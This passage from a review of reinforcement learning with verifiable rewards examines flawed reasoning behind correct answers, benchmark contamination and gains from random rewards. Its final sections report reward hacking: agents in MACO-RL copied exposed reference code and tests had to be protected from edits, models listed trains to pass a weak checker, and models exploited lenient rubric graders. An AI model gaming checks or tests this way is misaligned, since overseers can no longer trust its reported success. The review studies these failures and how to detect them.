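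Flawed solutions also inflated pass@k. Given 1,024 attempts per AIME 2024 problem, the model found a right answer to 57.9% of the problems but a verified solution to only 26.7%. Larger models also reached some right answers by flawed reasoning. On questions where the small model's right answers had all come from flawed reasoning, GPT-5 reached 29 right answers, 4 of them by flawed reasoning, and o4-mini reached 25, 12 of them by flawed reasoning. These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because Mang and colleagues chose questions that tend to produce flawed solutions.

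### Mistakes in successful agent runs

An error in a derivation can leave its answer without support, but an agent acting in an environment can make a mistake and recover. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read 2,880 runs by a 4B Qwen3 model and listed the errors in each, quoting the step where each one occurred. Successful runs averaged 3.4 errors and failed runs averaged 5.1.

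These runs came before RL, so RL didn't cause their errors, but an outcome reward would reinforce the errors in the successful runs. During Zhu and colleagues' own RL training, the model diagnosed its own errors, and 61.85% of the successful runs still contained at least one penalized error.

The averages don't show that successful runs were more careful. Failed runs continue to the limit of 30 steps, so a successful run of 15 steps with 3.4 errors has more errors per step than a failed run with 5.1. Many of the errors may be inefficiencies, such as searching the same place twice. A program confirmed that 95.4% of the reported errors had a matching quote at the cited step, but this doesn't show that the quoted action was a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its diagnosis.

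### Why do the results differ?

The results from Wen and colleagues and Ye and colleagues suggest that outcome rewards improve reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning can also get worse under these rewards. They first used SFT to teach models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format, listing candidate moves, estimating the win rate for each and picking the best. They then applied RL that rewarded the quality of the chosen move. They ran a similar experiment on GSM8K. The last column of the table shows a version of RL that also rewards the reasoning steps.

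| Model and measure | After SFT | After outcome-only RL | After RL with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B: best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B: choice agrees with its own analysis | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B: best move found | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B: choice agrees with its own analysis | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
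| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B: correct answers | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B: correct arithmetic steps | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B: answer agrees with the trace | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

After outcome-only RL, the Llama model found the best move in 54.1% of positions and contradicted its own analysis in 68.8%. These groups must overlap, so in at least 22.9% of positions it found the best move even though its analysis favoured another. On GSM8K, answers agreed with the trace less often, but the arithmetic improved slightly, contrary to the paper's abstract.

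The models' starting points may explain much of the conflict. Kim and colleagues' models already produced consistent traces after SFT, and the outcome reward did nothing to preserve that consistency. The models in the two favourable studies started RL without such training and often reasoned badly, so they had more room to improve. Uesato and colleagues' result falls in between. Their model had already learned from human solutions, and outcome-based training barely changed its rate of faulty reasoning. A direct test would run RL on the same model with and without prior SFT and have one judge assess all the results.

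The type of question matters too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500 but frequent when models had to choose the better of two responses and explain the choice. The paper attributes the difference to the number of possible answers, since a guess between two is right half the time. But AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and Mang and colleagues still found many right answers with flawed reasoning there. Difficulty is probably another factor, because a model that can easily solve a problem relies less on luck.

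The studies also used different standards. For MATH-500, a judge model compared each solution with a reference solution, while Mang and colleagues' annotators counted an unchecked division as a flaw. Two studies could therefore report very different rates for the same solutions.

### Rewarding the steps as well

In Kim and colleagues' version of RL with step rewards, a program extracts each claim from the trace and checks it against the rules of chess, a chess engine or the arithmetic. Accuracy stayed about the same, while the measured quality of the steps improved. Some of that improvement is expected because, on GSM8K, training rewarded the same arithmetic and consistency that the table measures. In a more independent test, three judge models rated traces from Qwen3-8B models with nearly equal accuracy. The traces averaged 3.42 out of 5 with step rewards and 2.58 after outcome-only RL without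 SFT. The method needs SFT to set the format of the traces and a reliable source to check each claim against, which many tasks lack.

Where a program can't check the steps, a second model can score them, as in DeepSeek's process supervision. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these scoring models can be biased and miscalibrated, and that RL can exploit them. Ye and colleagues saw this exploitation when they added step scores to the outcome reward. The trained models began to write long, repetitive steps that scored well, and they were less accurate than models trained on the outcome reward alone (47.3% versus 49.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 15.7% versus 23.6% for a Llama model).

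Their alternative, PROF, keeps the outcome reward and uses the step scores only to choose which rollouts to train on. It generates more rollouts than it needs, ranks the correct ones separately and keeps those with the best-scored steps. For the 7B model, accuracy rose to 51.7%, and 6% of correct responses had flaws, compared with 8% after ordinary GRPO. The filter is fairly weak. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct responses removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would remove 50%. About two-thirds of the discarded responses were sound. The extra rollouts and scoring also add to the compute needed for training.

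*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly limits its use of step scores. Fluent but wrong solutions can score highly, so the method adjusts the scores according to whether the final answer was right and uses them only for relative comparisons. It improved pass@1 on several mathematics benchmarks.

More specific criteria may work better. Mang and colleagues trained with a reward model that scores the whole solution against a problem-specific rubric. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps became 71% less frequent. The model still found a correct answer but no verified solution for another 21.3% of the problems.

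In training agents, Zhu and colleagues penalised the steps that the model diagnosed as errors, while ensuring that successful runs still scored higher than failed ones. Their 4B model completed 91.0% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO from the same starting model. On question answering with a search tool, where runs last at most four steps, it did worse than GiGPO (43.8% against 46.5%). Before RL, the model's diagnoses placed the main error within two steps of the correct position only 48% of the time.

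Rewarding individual steps can make reasoning traces less sound. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5B model on GSM8K and rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched calculations in the reference solution. Accuracy reached 63.7%, compared with 53.8% under an outcome reward. But on 45 questions examined more closely, 22% of the traces were valid, compared with 40% under the outcome reward, although they claim higher step validity in the abstract. The traces also became longer and contradicted themselves more often, despite a penalty for excessive length.

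A reward that was 90% process and 10% outcome gave 61.1% accuracy and 60% valid traces. Reversing the weights gave 49.3% accuracy, less than the outcome reward gave alone. The difference between 22% and 40% valid traces is only eight questions, so the ranking of the rewards on this measure is uncertain.

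## Is the gain recall of test questions seen before?

Language models train on web text that includes many published benchmarks and their solutions. A model that has already seen the test questions is called contaminated. It may still score modestly before RL because it doesn't reliably produce the answers it has memorized. If RL makes it produce those answers more reliably, accuracy rises without any improvement in problem-solving.

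### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them unrelated to whether the answer was correct, and tested it on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The right final answer | 29.1 |
| Incorrect label | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Nothing (half of all responses, picked by chance) | 21.4 |
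| Format | A boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The random reward produced 74% as much gain as the correct reward. Llama models didn't benefit in the same way. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. They also added little to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the Qwen model already trained to follow a chat format.

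A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do, such as recalling answers, using a good method more often or writing in the format the test expects.

### How can noise change a model?

Under a random reward, a rollout's advantage is as likely to be negative as positive, so the updates should cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the remaining imbalance in the updates to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move.

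The limit is often 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than that, further upward pushes have no effect, but downward pushes still do. Once it has fallen by more than that, only upward pushes do. In two examples from Wu and colleagues, a token with probability 0.5 can drift up to 0.6 or down to 0.4 before training pulls it back, while a token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before any downward correction began, which is impossible. The second token can only be corrected upward, so random rewards tend to make very likely tokens even more likely.

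Shao and colleagues think that training with spurious rewards strengthened the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions, even though nothing runs the code. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, reports in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the share of solutions containing code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Accuracy rose along with it. If writing code helps the model calculate, a gain from this habit isn't recall of test questions.

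Some of the gain may also arise because the base model was tested with a poor prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a different prompt, without any training, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the accuracy it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in an online critique of several such studies, argue that RL should at least beat ordinary prompting with worked examples before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

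### Completing a question from its first words

Wu and colleagues tested whether Qwen had memorised the benchmark by showing it only the beginning of each question. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. From the first 40% of the text, which stops before any mention of 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and solved it correctly, answering 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question about divisors and answered 16.

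The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing part exactly when it saw the first 60% of a question.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

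AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after the Qwen2.5 models, and there were no exact completions on either. With 40% of each question missing, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly, but only 2.0% of LiveMathBench questions. Llama's figures were 2.4% and 1.0%.

A model can sometimes guess how a question ends when it sees most of the text. With 80% of each question visible, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions, which it can't have memorised, and 17.8% of the MATH-500 questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result is harder to explain by guessing, because it completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 questions from only the first 40% of the text.

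A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions than a high rate is that it has. The model could have been trained on a reworded version of a question, or have memorized the answer without the question's exact wording. Even a high rate shows only that the model has memorized the questions, not that the gain from RL came from recalling them.

### Random rewards on fresh problems

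Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the training on problems that couldn't have leaked. Their generator, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 problems and validated on 300, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step expressions.

The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be positive. They used partial credit instead:

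reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 90 earns 0.45.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the model before RL, so the gain went beyond producing its earlier best answers more often. Random rewards gave small, unstable improvements on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step problems. Wu and colleagues attributed these improvements to learning the format. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never beat its own best of 16.

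Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Their experiment supports this, but besides contamination, it also changed the training problems, the correct reward, and the skill being tested, from competition mathematics to long arithmetic. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with a chain of divisions. A more direct test would give new competition problems to the model trained with random rewards on competition problems.

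They also compared the models' responses before and after RL. After random rewards, the overlap in wording was 0.601 on MATH-500 and 0.247 on five-step arithmetic, which they take as a further sign of recall. But the overlap on MATH-500 was also 0.555 after correct rewards, so it varied more with the set of problems than with the reward.

### What changed inside the models

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for recall in the internal computations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first repeated the partial-question test on more models. Qwen3-8B showed the same memorisation pattern, but Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not.

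They then tracked perplexity during training that rewarded incorrect answers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every token one quarter. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity on the correct answers fell despite this reward, while its perplexity on the text as a whole rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high. We would expect this pattern if training strengthened a direct link from familiar questions to stored answers while making the model worse at predicting text in general.

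To locate the link, Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain carried over. Copying activity from the MLP blocks, which researchers associate with stored facts, carried over more of the gain than copying it from the attention heads. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They also report that scaling particular neurons in these layers could strengthen or weaken the performance due to contamination.

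This does not prove recall, for two reasons. Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, so a question it solved because of better formatting would also count. The contrast with Llama is also limited evidence, because Llama gained nothing from the spurious rewards and so there was no improvement to copy across.

Minerva was one of the two benchmarks whose scores changed most under spurious rewards, but in the partial-question test, Wu and colleagues found just one exact completion among Minerva's 272 questions. Either that test misses some contamination, or something other than recall raised the Minerva score.

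On LiveMathBench, where recall is unlikely, spurious rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy only slightly. The same questions improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. Spurious rewards therefore seem to help this model a little without recall, but the large gains appeared only on older benchmarks.

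### Do stronger models gain without contamination?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both clipping and contamination as explanations. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with random rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 often rose with clipping off and could fall with clipping on. Clipping rarely affected more than about one token in a thousand, and they calculate that the ordinary part of each update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

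The runs without clipping are better evidence than the comparison of sizes, which can't rule out a small bias. Even a small bias can build up over many updates, while the ordinary part of the update is noise that tends to cancel out.

They did find that clipping lowers entropy, a measure of how varied a model's responses are. Lower entropy can help a model that is usually right, because the model commits to its most likely answer. But it was not necessary for the gains, since accuracy also improved in runs where entropy rose. It was not sufficient either, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy drifted up and down with little improvement when they switched it to harder training problems from past AIME competitions.

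Their own explanation is that random rewards help strong models but not weak ones. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping. Training then became unstable and accuracy collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less, although it may be contaminated too.

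A simple calculation supports part of this account. Suppose n of the 16 rollouts for a question are correct. Under an accurate reward, the correct rollouts' rewards exceed the group mean by a total of n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 if eight rollouts are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. Chen, Li and colleagues show that a random reward loses exactly this amount on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for eight correct rollouts and 0.66 for fourteen. Training is therefore less erratic for a model that is usually right. But because the average loss equals the whole amount, a random reward does not, on average, push even a strong model towards correct answers. The calculation therefore explains why strong models have smoother training curves, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

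Contamination also remains possible, because most of these results come from MATH-500, and Chen, Li and colleagues say that both the base model and the teacher of their distilled Llama show signs of contamination on it. The weak result for the 1.5B model suggests that contamination alone isn't enough for a large gain, but it doesn't show that a large gain is possible without contamination.

### A random-reward run as a control

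A run with random rewards is a useful control. The researcher keeps the model, training questions and number of updates the same and replaces only the reward. Any gain that remains didn't require information about which answers were correct.

In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated logic questions into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and trained Qwen3-8B on them. The model averaged 90.00% on six benchmarks before RL and 92.70% after RL with a reward for correct, properly structured responses. When rewards were instead drawn at random between 0 and 1, it averaged 91.94%, a gain 72% as large.

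The remaining difference of 0.76 points is about 13 of the 1,700 test questions. The study describes this margin as modest and takes it as a sign that the task reward contributed something, but that is uncertain without repeated training runs. The full method, which also rewards separate lines of reasoning and repairs failed proofs, reached 96.53%, so the control casts more doubt on the gain from ordinary GRPO than on the full method.

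The control can't show what produced the 1.94-point gain from random rewards. Yan and colleagues found signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B on mathematics benchmarks, but a partial-question test on the logic benchmarks would be needed to show whether recall matters there too. Better formatting or chance could also explain the gain.

The random-reward control also misses some shortcuts. If the training environment leaks answers, a model can earn the correct-answer reward by copying them, but copying earns no more on average than any other response when rewards are random. The random-reward run would then show little or no gain, even if all of the gain under the correct reward came from copying.

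Ideally, researchers would run the control several times and on more than one model family. The control also matters for other studies of the same models, such as Ye and colleagues'. Their large accuracy gain also came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so some of it might have appeared without correct rewards. Their finding that flawed reasoning became rarer is harder to explain this way, unless the model was also recalling whole solutions.

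### The Oracle Performance Gap

Another way to study the effect of seen questions is to train on the test set deliberately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, from a different team, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another, the oracle, on its test questions. They then gave both copies the test questions and calculated

Oracle Performance Gap = (oracle's accuracy − other copy's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy

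On GSM8K, for example, the copies of a 3B model scored 87.98% and 87.04%, a relative gap of 1.07% (0.94/87.98). The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepScaler contains competition mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams.

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% |
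| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% | 0.53% |

Training on the test questions themselves gave almost no advantage. The gap also stayed small with Llama-3-8B, with another RL algorithm and on other question-answering benchmarks. These figures are averages over ten evaluation runs. The 2025 preprint of *Rethinking RL Evaluation* had earlier reported a DeepScaler gap of −5.07% for the same model size, so a single evaluation can be misleading.

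SFT produced much larger gaps, such as 34.58% on MATH for the 7B model. But SFT also seems to have damaged the model, which complicates the comparison. Even the copy trained on the MATH test questions scored only 64.2%, below the 68.8% the model scored before any training.

### What does a near-zero gap mean?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that keeping test questions out of training is no longer enough to measure generalisation under RL, because a model does just as well on them whether or not it has trained on them. They suspect that the training and test questions are too similar.

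Genuine learning would also produce a near-zero gap. A student who has understood fractions from one set of exercises should do about as well on a second set as a student who practised on that second set. HeadQA could be an example, since accuracy rose by 23 points with a gap of about half a percent.

The oracle may also be weak. RL only reinforces correct answers that the model produces, so in these experiments the model learned nothing from a question if all five rollouts were wrong. Training on a test question therefore doesn't guarantee that the model memorises its answer. One check, proposed here, would be to include questions with deliberately wrong reference answers and see whether the model learns those answers.

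Earlier contamination could also produce a near-zero gap. If the base model had already memorised both the training and the test questions, RL on either set might make it better at recalling all of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues dismiss leakage in the base model because RL clearly raised its score. This argument fails because Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved a great deal under random rewards on a benchmark it had largely memorised. The gap measures only what the model gains from seeing the test questions during RL, so it can't detect earlier exposure.

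### Stress tests

Because the gap can't distinguish these explanations, Chen, Zhang and colleagues added tests in which the questions differ more from the training data.

To test the effect of difficulty, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort mathematics problems into five levels and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The five 7B copies had similar average accuracy, from 78.6% to 80.1%, but these averages hide a difference between levels. On the hardest problems, the copy trained on them beat the average of the others by 9.1 points, compared with 2.6 points on the easiest level.

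The cause of the difference is unclear, because each copy was tested on its own training problems. The copy trained on the hardest level may have become better at hard problems in general, or it may have learned those particular problems. If it learned those particular problems, RL on test questions can raise scores on those questions, at least when they are hard, and the near-zero gaps on whole benchmarks hide this effect.

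To test more distant material, they trained on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The 7B model beat its base model by 7.25 points on the most similar group and 5.00 on the third, but scored 2.50 points below it on the least similar. The 3B model went from a gain of 2.25 points on the most similar group to a loss of 3.75 on the least similar.

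The decline is fairly convincing because it continues across all five groups in both models. The claim that training became harmful is weaker, since losses of 2.50 and 3.75 points are two and three questions out of 80. The size of the gain on similar problems is also uncertain, because the preprint reported 17.5 points for the most similar group, far above either published figure.

The third test uses counterfactual problems, in which the model must apply an invented rule in place of a familiar rule of mathematics. For example, one problem puts addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, so 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. An answer counts as correct only if it follows the new rule.

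| RL-trained model | Ordinary MATH problems | Counterfactual problems |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 64.2% | 36.0% |
| 7B | 74.8% | 41.2% |

In the example Chen, Zhang and colleagues examine, the model ignored the new order of operations and used the standard one. Faulty problems can't explain most of the drop, since three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable.

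But the test measures whether a model follows the information in front of it when that conflicts with what it has learned, as did the swapped passages that Cao and colleagues gave their Reader. This is different from recall of test questions, because a mathematics model ought to know the standard order of operations and can apply it by habit without having seen the question before.

The comparison also covers only models that had already been through RL. The base models might fail on the counterfactual problems just as often, in which case RL didn't cause the weakness. They might even fail more often, which would mean that some of the improvement from RL carries over to unfamiliar rules. Testing the base models on the same problems would show how much RL changed accuracy on them.

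## How much reward comes from exploiting the checker or the environment?

Recalled answers come from a model's earlier training. A model can also find an answer while it works on a task, or earn reward for a response that doesn't solve the task.

A faulty checker accepts incorrect solutions, such as a program that passes the tests but fails on other inputs. The environment is everything the model can use while it works, including files, tools and records. A leaky environment exposes the answer, which has the same effect as the stray line in the pencil example.

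Regrading responses with a correct checker, as Wang and colleagues did, finds wrong answers that the original checker accepted, but it doesn't find copied answers, because those are correct. To find copying, the evaluator has to read the record of what the model did, or remove the exposed answer and run the task again.

### Finding the reference code

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models as agents, which run commands and edit files to complete a task. In one environment, CodeWorld, the agent adds features to existing software from a written specification and earns reward only if all the required tests pass. Copies of working code for those features remained in the environment, and some agents found and used them.

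In one early training run, agents exploited exposed code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. If 200 of 1,000 attempts earned reward, about 123 attempts would have used exposed code, and 86 of those (70%) would have earned reward, compared with 114 of the other 877 (13%). Attempts that used exposed code were therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn reward, and this ratio is the same whatever the overall success rate.

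The 42.84% matters more for judging an accuracy gain, because an agent that copies code and still fails the tests adds nothing to accuracy. The 12.33% measures how often agents used exposed code, but it greatly understates how much of their measured success involved it.

The 42.84% figure is a share of the successes, not of the gain. Suppose RL raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, and 43% of the later successes, or 8.6 percentage points, used exposed code. If the base model never used exposed code, copying could account for 8.6 of the 10 points gained. If 43% of the base model's successes also used it, copying could account for only 4.3. Both figures are upper limits, unless the audit missed some cases, because some of the agents might have solved the task without copying.

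Training can make copying more common, especially on hard tasks. In one experiment on feature development, a screening model had failed all eight attempts at 82.66% of the tasks. If the only successful attempt at such a task is a copied one, training reinforces copying, as in the hard version of the pencil example. Zhang and colleagues' training method also favours tasks that the model has solved only occasionally, so a single copied solution could make a task count as partly learned and cause it to be sampled more often.

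To repair the environment, they removed the version history that exposed the solutions, along with leftover copies of the code. They also protected the test files so agents couldn't change how the tests worked. These changes blocked the exploits they had identified. They don't report how often agents exploited the environment afterwards or how much accuracy changed, so the share of the gain that depended on exposed code is unknown.

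Agents also exploited exposed code during evaluation, including on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The stronger of the two models that Zhang and colleagues trained rose from 70.2% to 79.0% on that benchmark. If the repair removed every leak before the final tests, copying explains none of the rise. Auditing both models' successful attempts would determine whether copying contributed.

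### A grader that overlooked errors

The same project also had a faulty checker in Claw-Anything, an environment of office tasks where a language model helped grade the agent's work. One attempt received the full reward of 1.0 even though the software had rejected malformed tool calls 90 times in 144 turns. Two training steps later, every Claw-Anything attempt used for training contained rejected calls, and the reward soon collapsed.

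Zhang and colleagues needed three rounds of repairs. They first deducted 0.1 for each malformed call, then shortened the attempts, and finally ended an attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call. Training then stayed stable for 100 steps. The reward curve had given little warning because reward was high despite a defect that eventually made the agent unable to do the work.

A checker's error rate alone doesn't predict how much a model will exploit it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two conflicting views in earlier research: that RL tolerates wrongly accepted answers and any exploitation comes from the base model, or that RL amplifies exploitation. The study found more exploitation when a checker's errors were more universal, which seems to mean that the same wrong response worked on more prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A shared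 model can apply an exploit learned on one prompt to all the others, but it has no consistent pattern to learn when the errors are scattered.

### Renaming the trains

For some tasks, an evaluator can expose a shortcut by changing details that shouldn't matter. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which a model is given facts about several trains and has to write a rule that explains which ones go east. The usual checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if every direction is right, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains without finding a rule.

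Their method, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, applies the same response to a second version of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colours, lengths and directions. Suppose trains 0 and 2 each have a short red car and go east, while train 1 has a long blue car and goes west. In the second version, trains 0, 1 and 2 become trains 7, 8 and 9.

| Response | Original names | New names |
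|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
| Trains 0 and 2 go east | Pass | Fail |
| A train goes east if it has a short car | Pass | Pass |

The list fails because no train is called 0 or 2 after the renaming. The rule about short cars passes both tests even if colour actually determines the direction, because the two features always occur together in these trains. Renaming therefore shows whether a response depends on names, but not whether its rule would hold for new trains. A model could also list each eastbound train by its unique combination of features, and that list would still pass after renaming.

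Helff and colleagues tested models on 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The table gives results for the 250 hardest. The last column adds the shortcuts to the puzzles solved under renaming, which gives the score the usual checker would have reported.

| Model | Solved under renaming | Shortcuts | Score with the usual checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
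| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 Nano would have seemed the best of these models under the usual checker, although it found a valid rule for only 3% of the puzzles. GPT-5 Mini used more shortcuts when it did more computation. Across all 1,000 puzzles, it used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. The extra computation also helped it solve more puzzles properly.

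All the shortcuts came from models that Helff and colleagues classed as RLVR-trained, though they had to presume this for OpenAI's models. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR used no shortcuts. The models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that the checker caused the shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. One copy earned reward from the usual checker, and the other from the version with new names. They then scored both copies out of 10 with each checker.

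For the copy trained on the usual checker, the scores with original and new names rose together until about step 250. The score with original names then kept rising while the score with new names levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by step 500. For the copy trained with new names, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that training with a weak checker can lead a model to use shortcuts, although it comes from one run per checker on one type of puzzle.

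Role Anchor might have suppressed legitimate learning along with planted answers. Changing the checker also avoids this problem, because a real rule earns the same reward with either set of names. Renaming therefore removes the benefit of listing trains without penalising rule-finding.

The method works well here because the response is a rule, which a program can apply to another puzzle. A mathematics answer such as 12 can't be reused this way, so the evaluator would have to change the numbers in the problem and ask again. If only the wording changed, a memorised answer would still be correct.

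### Comparing the training checker with stronger judges

Many tasks have no answer that a simple program can check. In medicine, for example, a developer may write a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) for each question and have a language model decide which criteria a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions with two checkers, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the graders.

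Every 25 training iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training checker had newly credited since the last evaluation. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. If the checker newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and all three members reject the same eight, the rate is 40%.

| Training checker | Medicine | Science |
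|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak checker, training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong checker, the two scores stayed close. The weak-checker pattern also held for larger models (14B and 32B) trained on medical questions.

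Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three main types. In 36.0% of cases, the checker gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug without its dose. In 34.6%, it credited something that the response had only implied or left out. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or topic instead of the precise claim. The weak checker made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both.

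The rising exploitation rate may overstate how much the model learned to exploit the checker. Responses change between evaluations, so some criteria gain or lose credit by chance. As real progress slows, chance gains make up more of the new credits, and a lenient checker will be wrong about a growing share of those credits. The rate was already 39% in the first medical evaluation, before the model had much time to learn an exploit.

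HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gives better evidence of a real loss. The medical model trained with the weak checker peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong checker ended at 0.316. Because the first model kept three quarters of its gain, its final exploitation rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of its overall gain was false.

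### When the rubric leaves something out

A checker can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse responses. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong checker over its base model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the base model on 78.4%.

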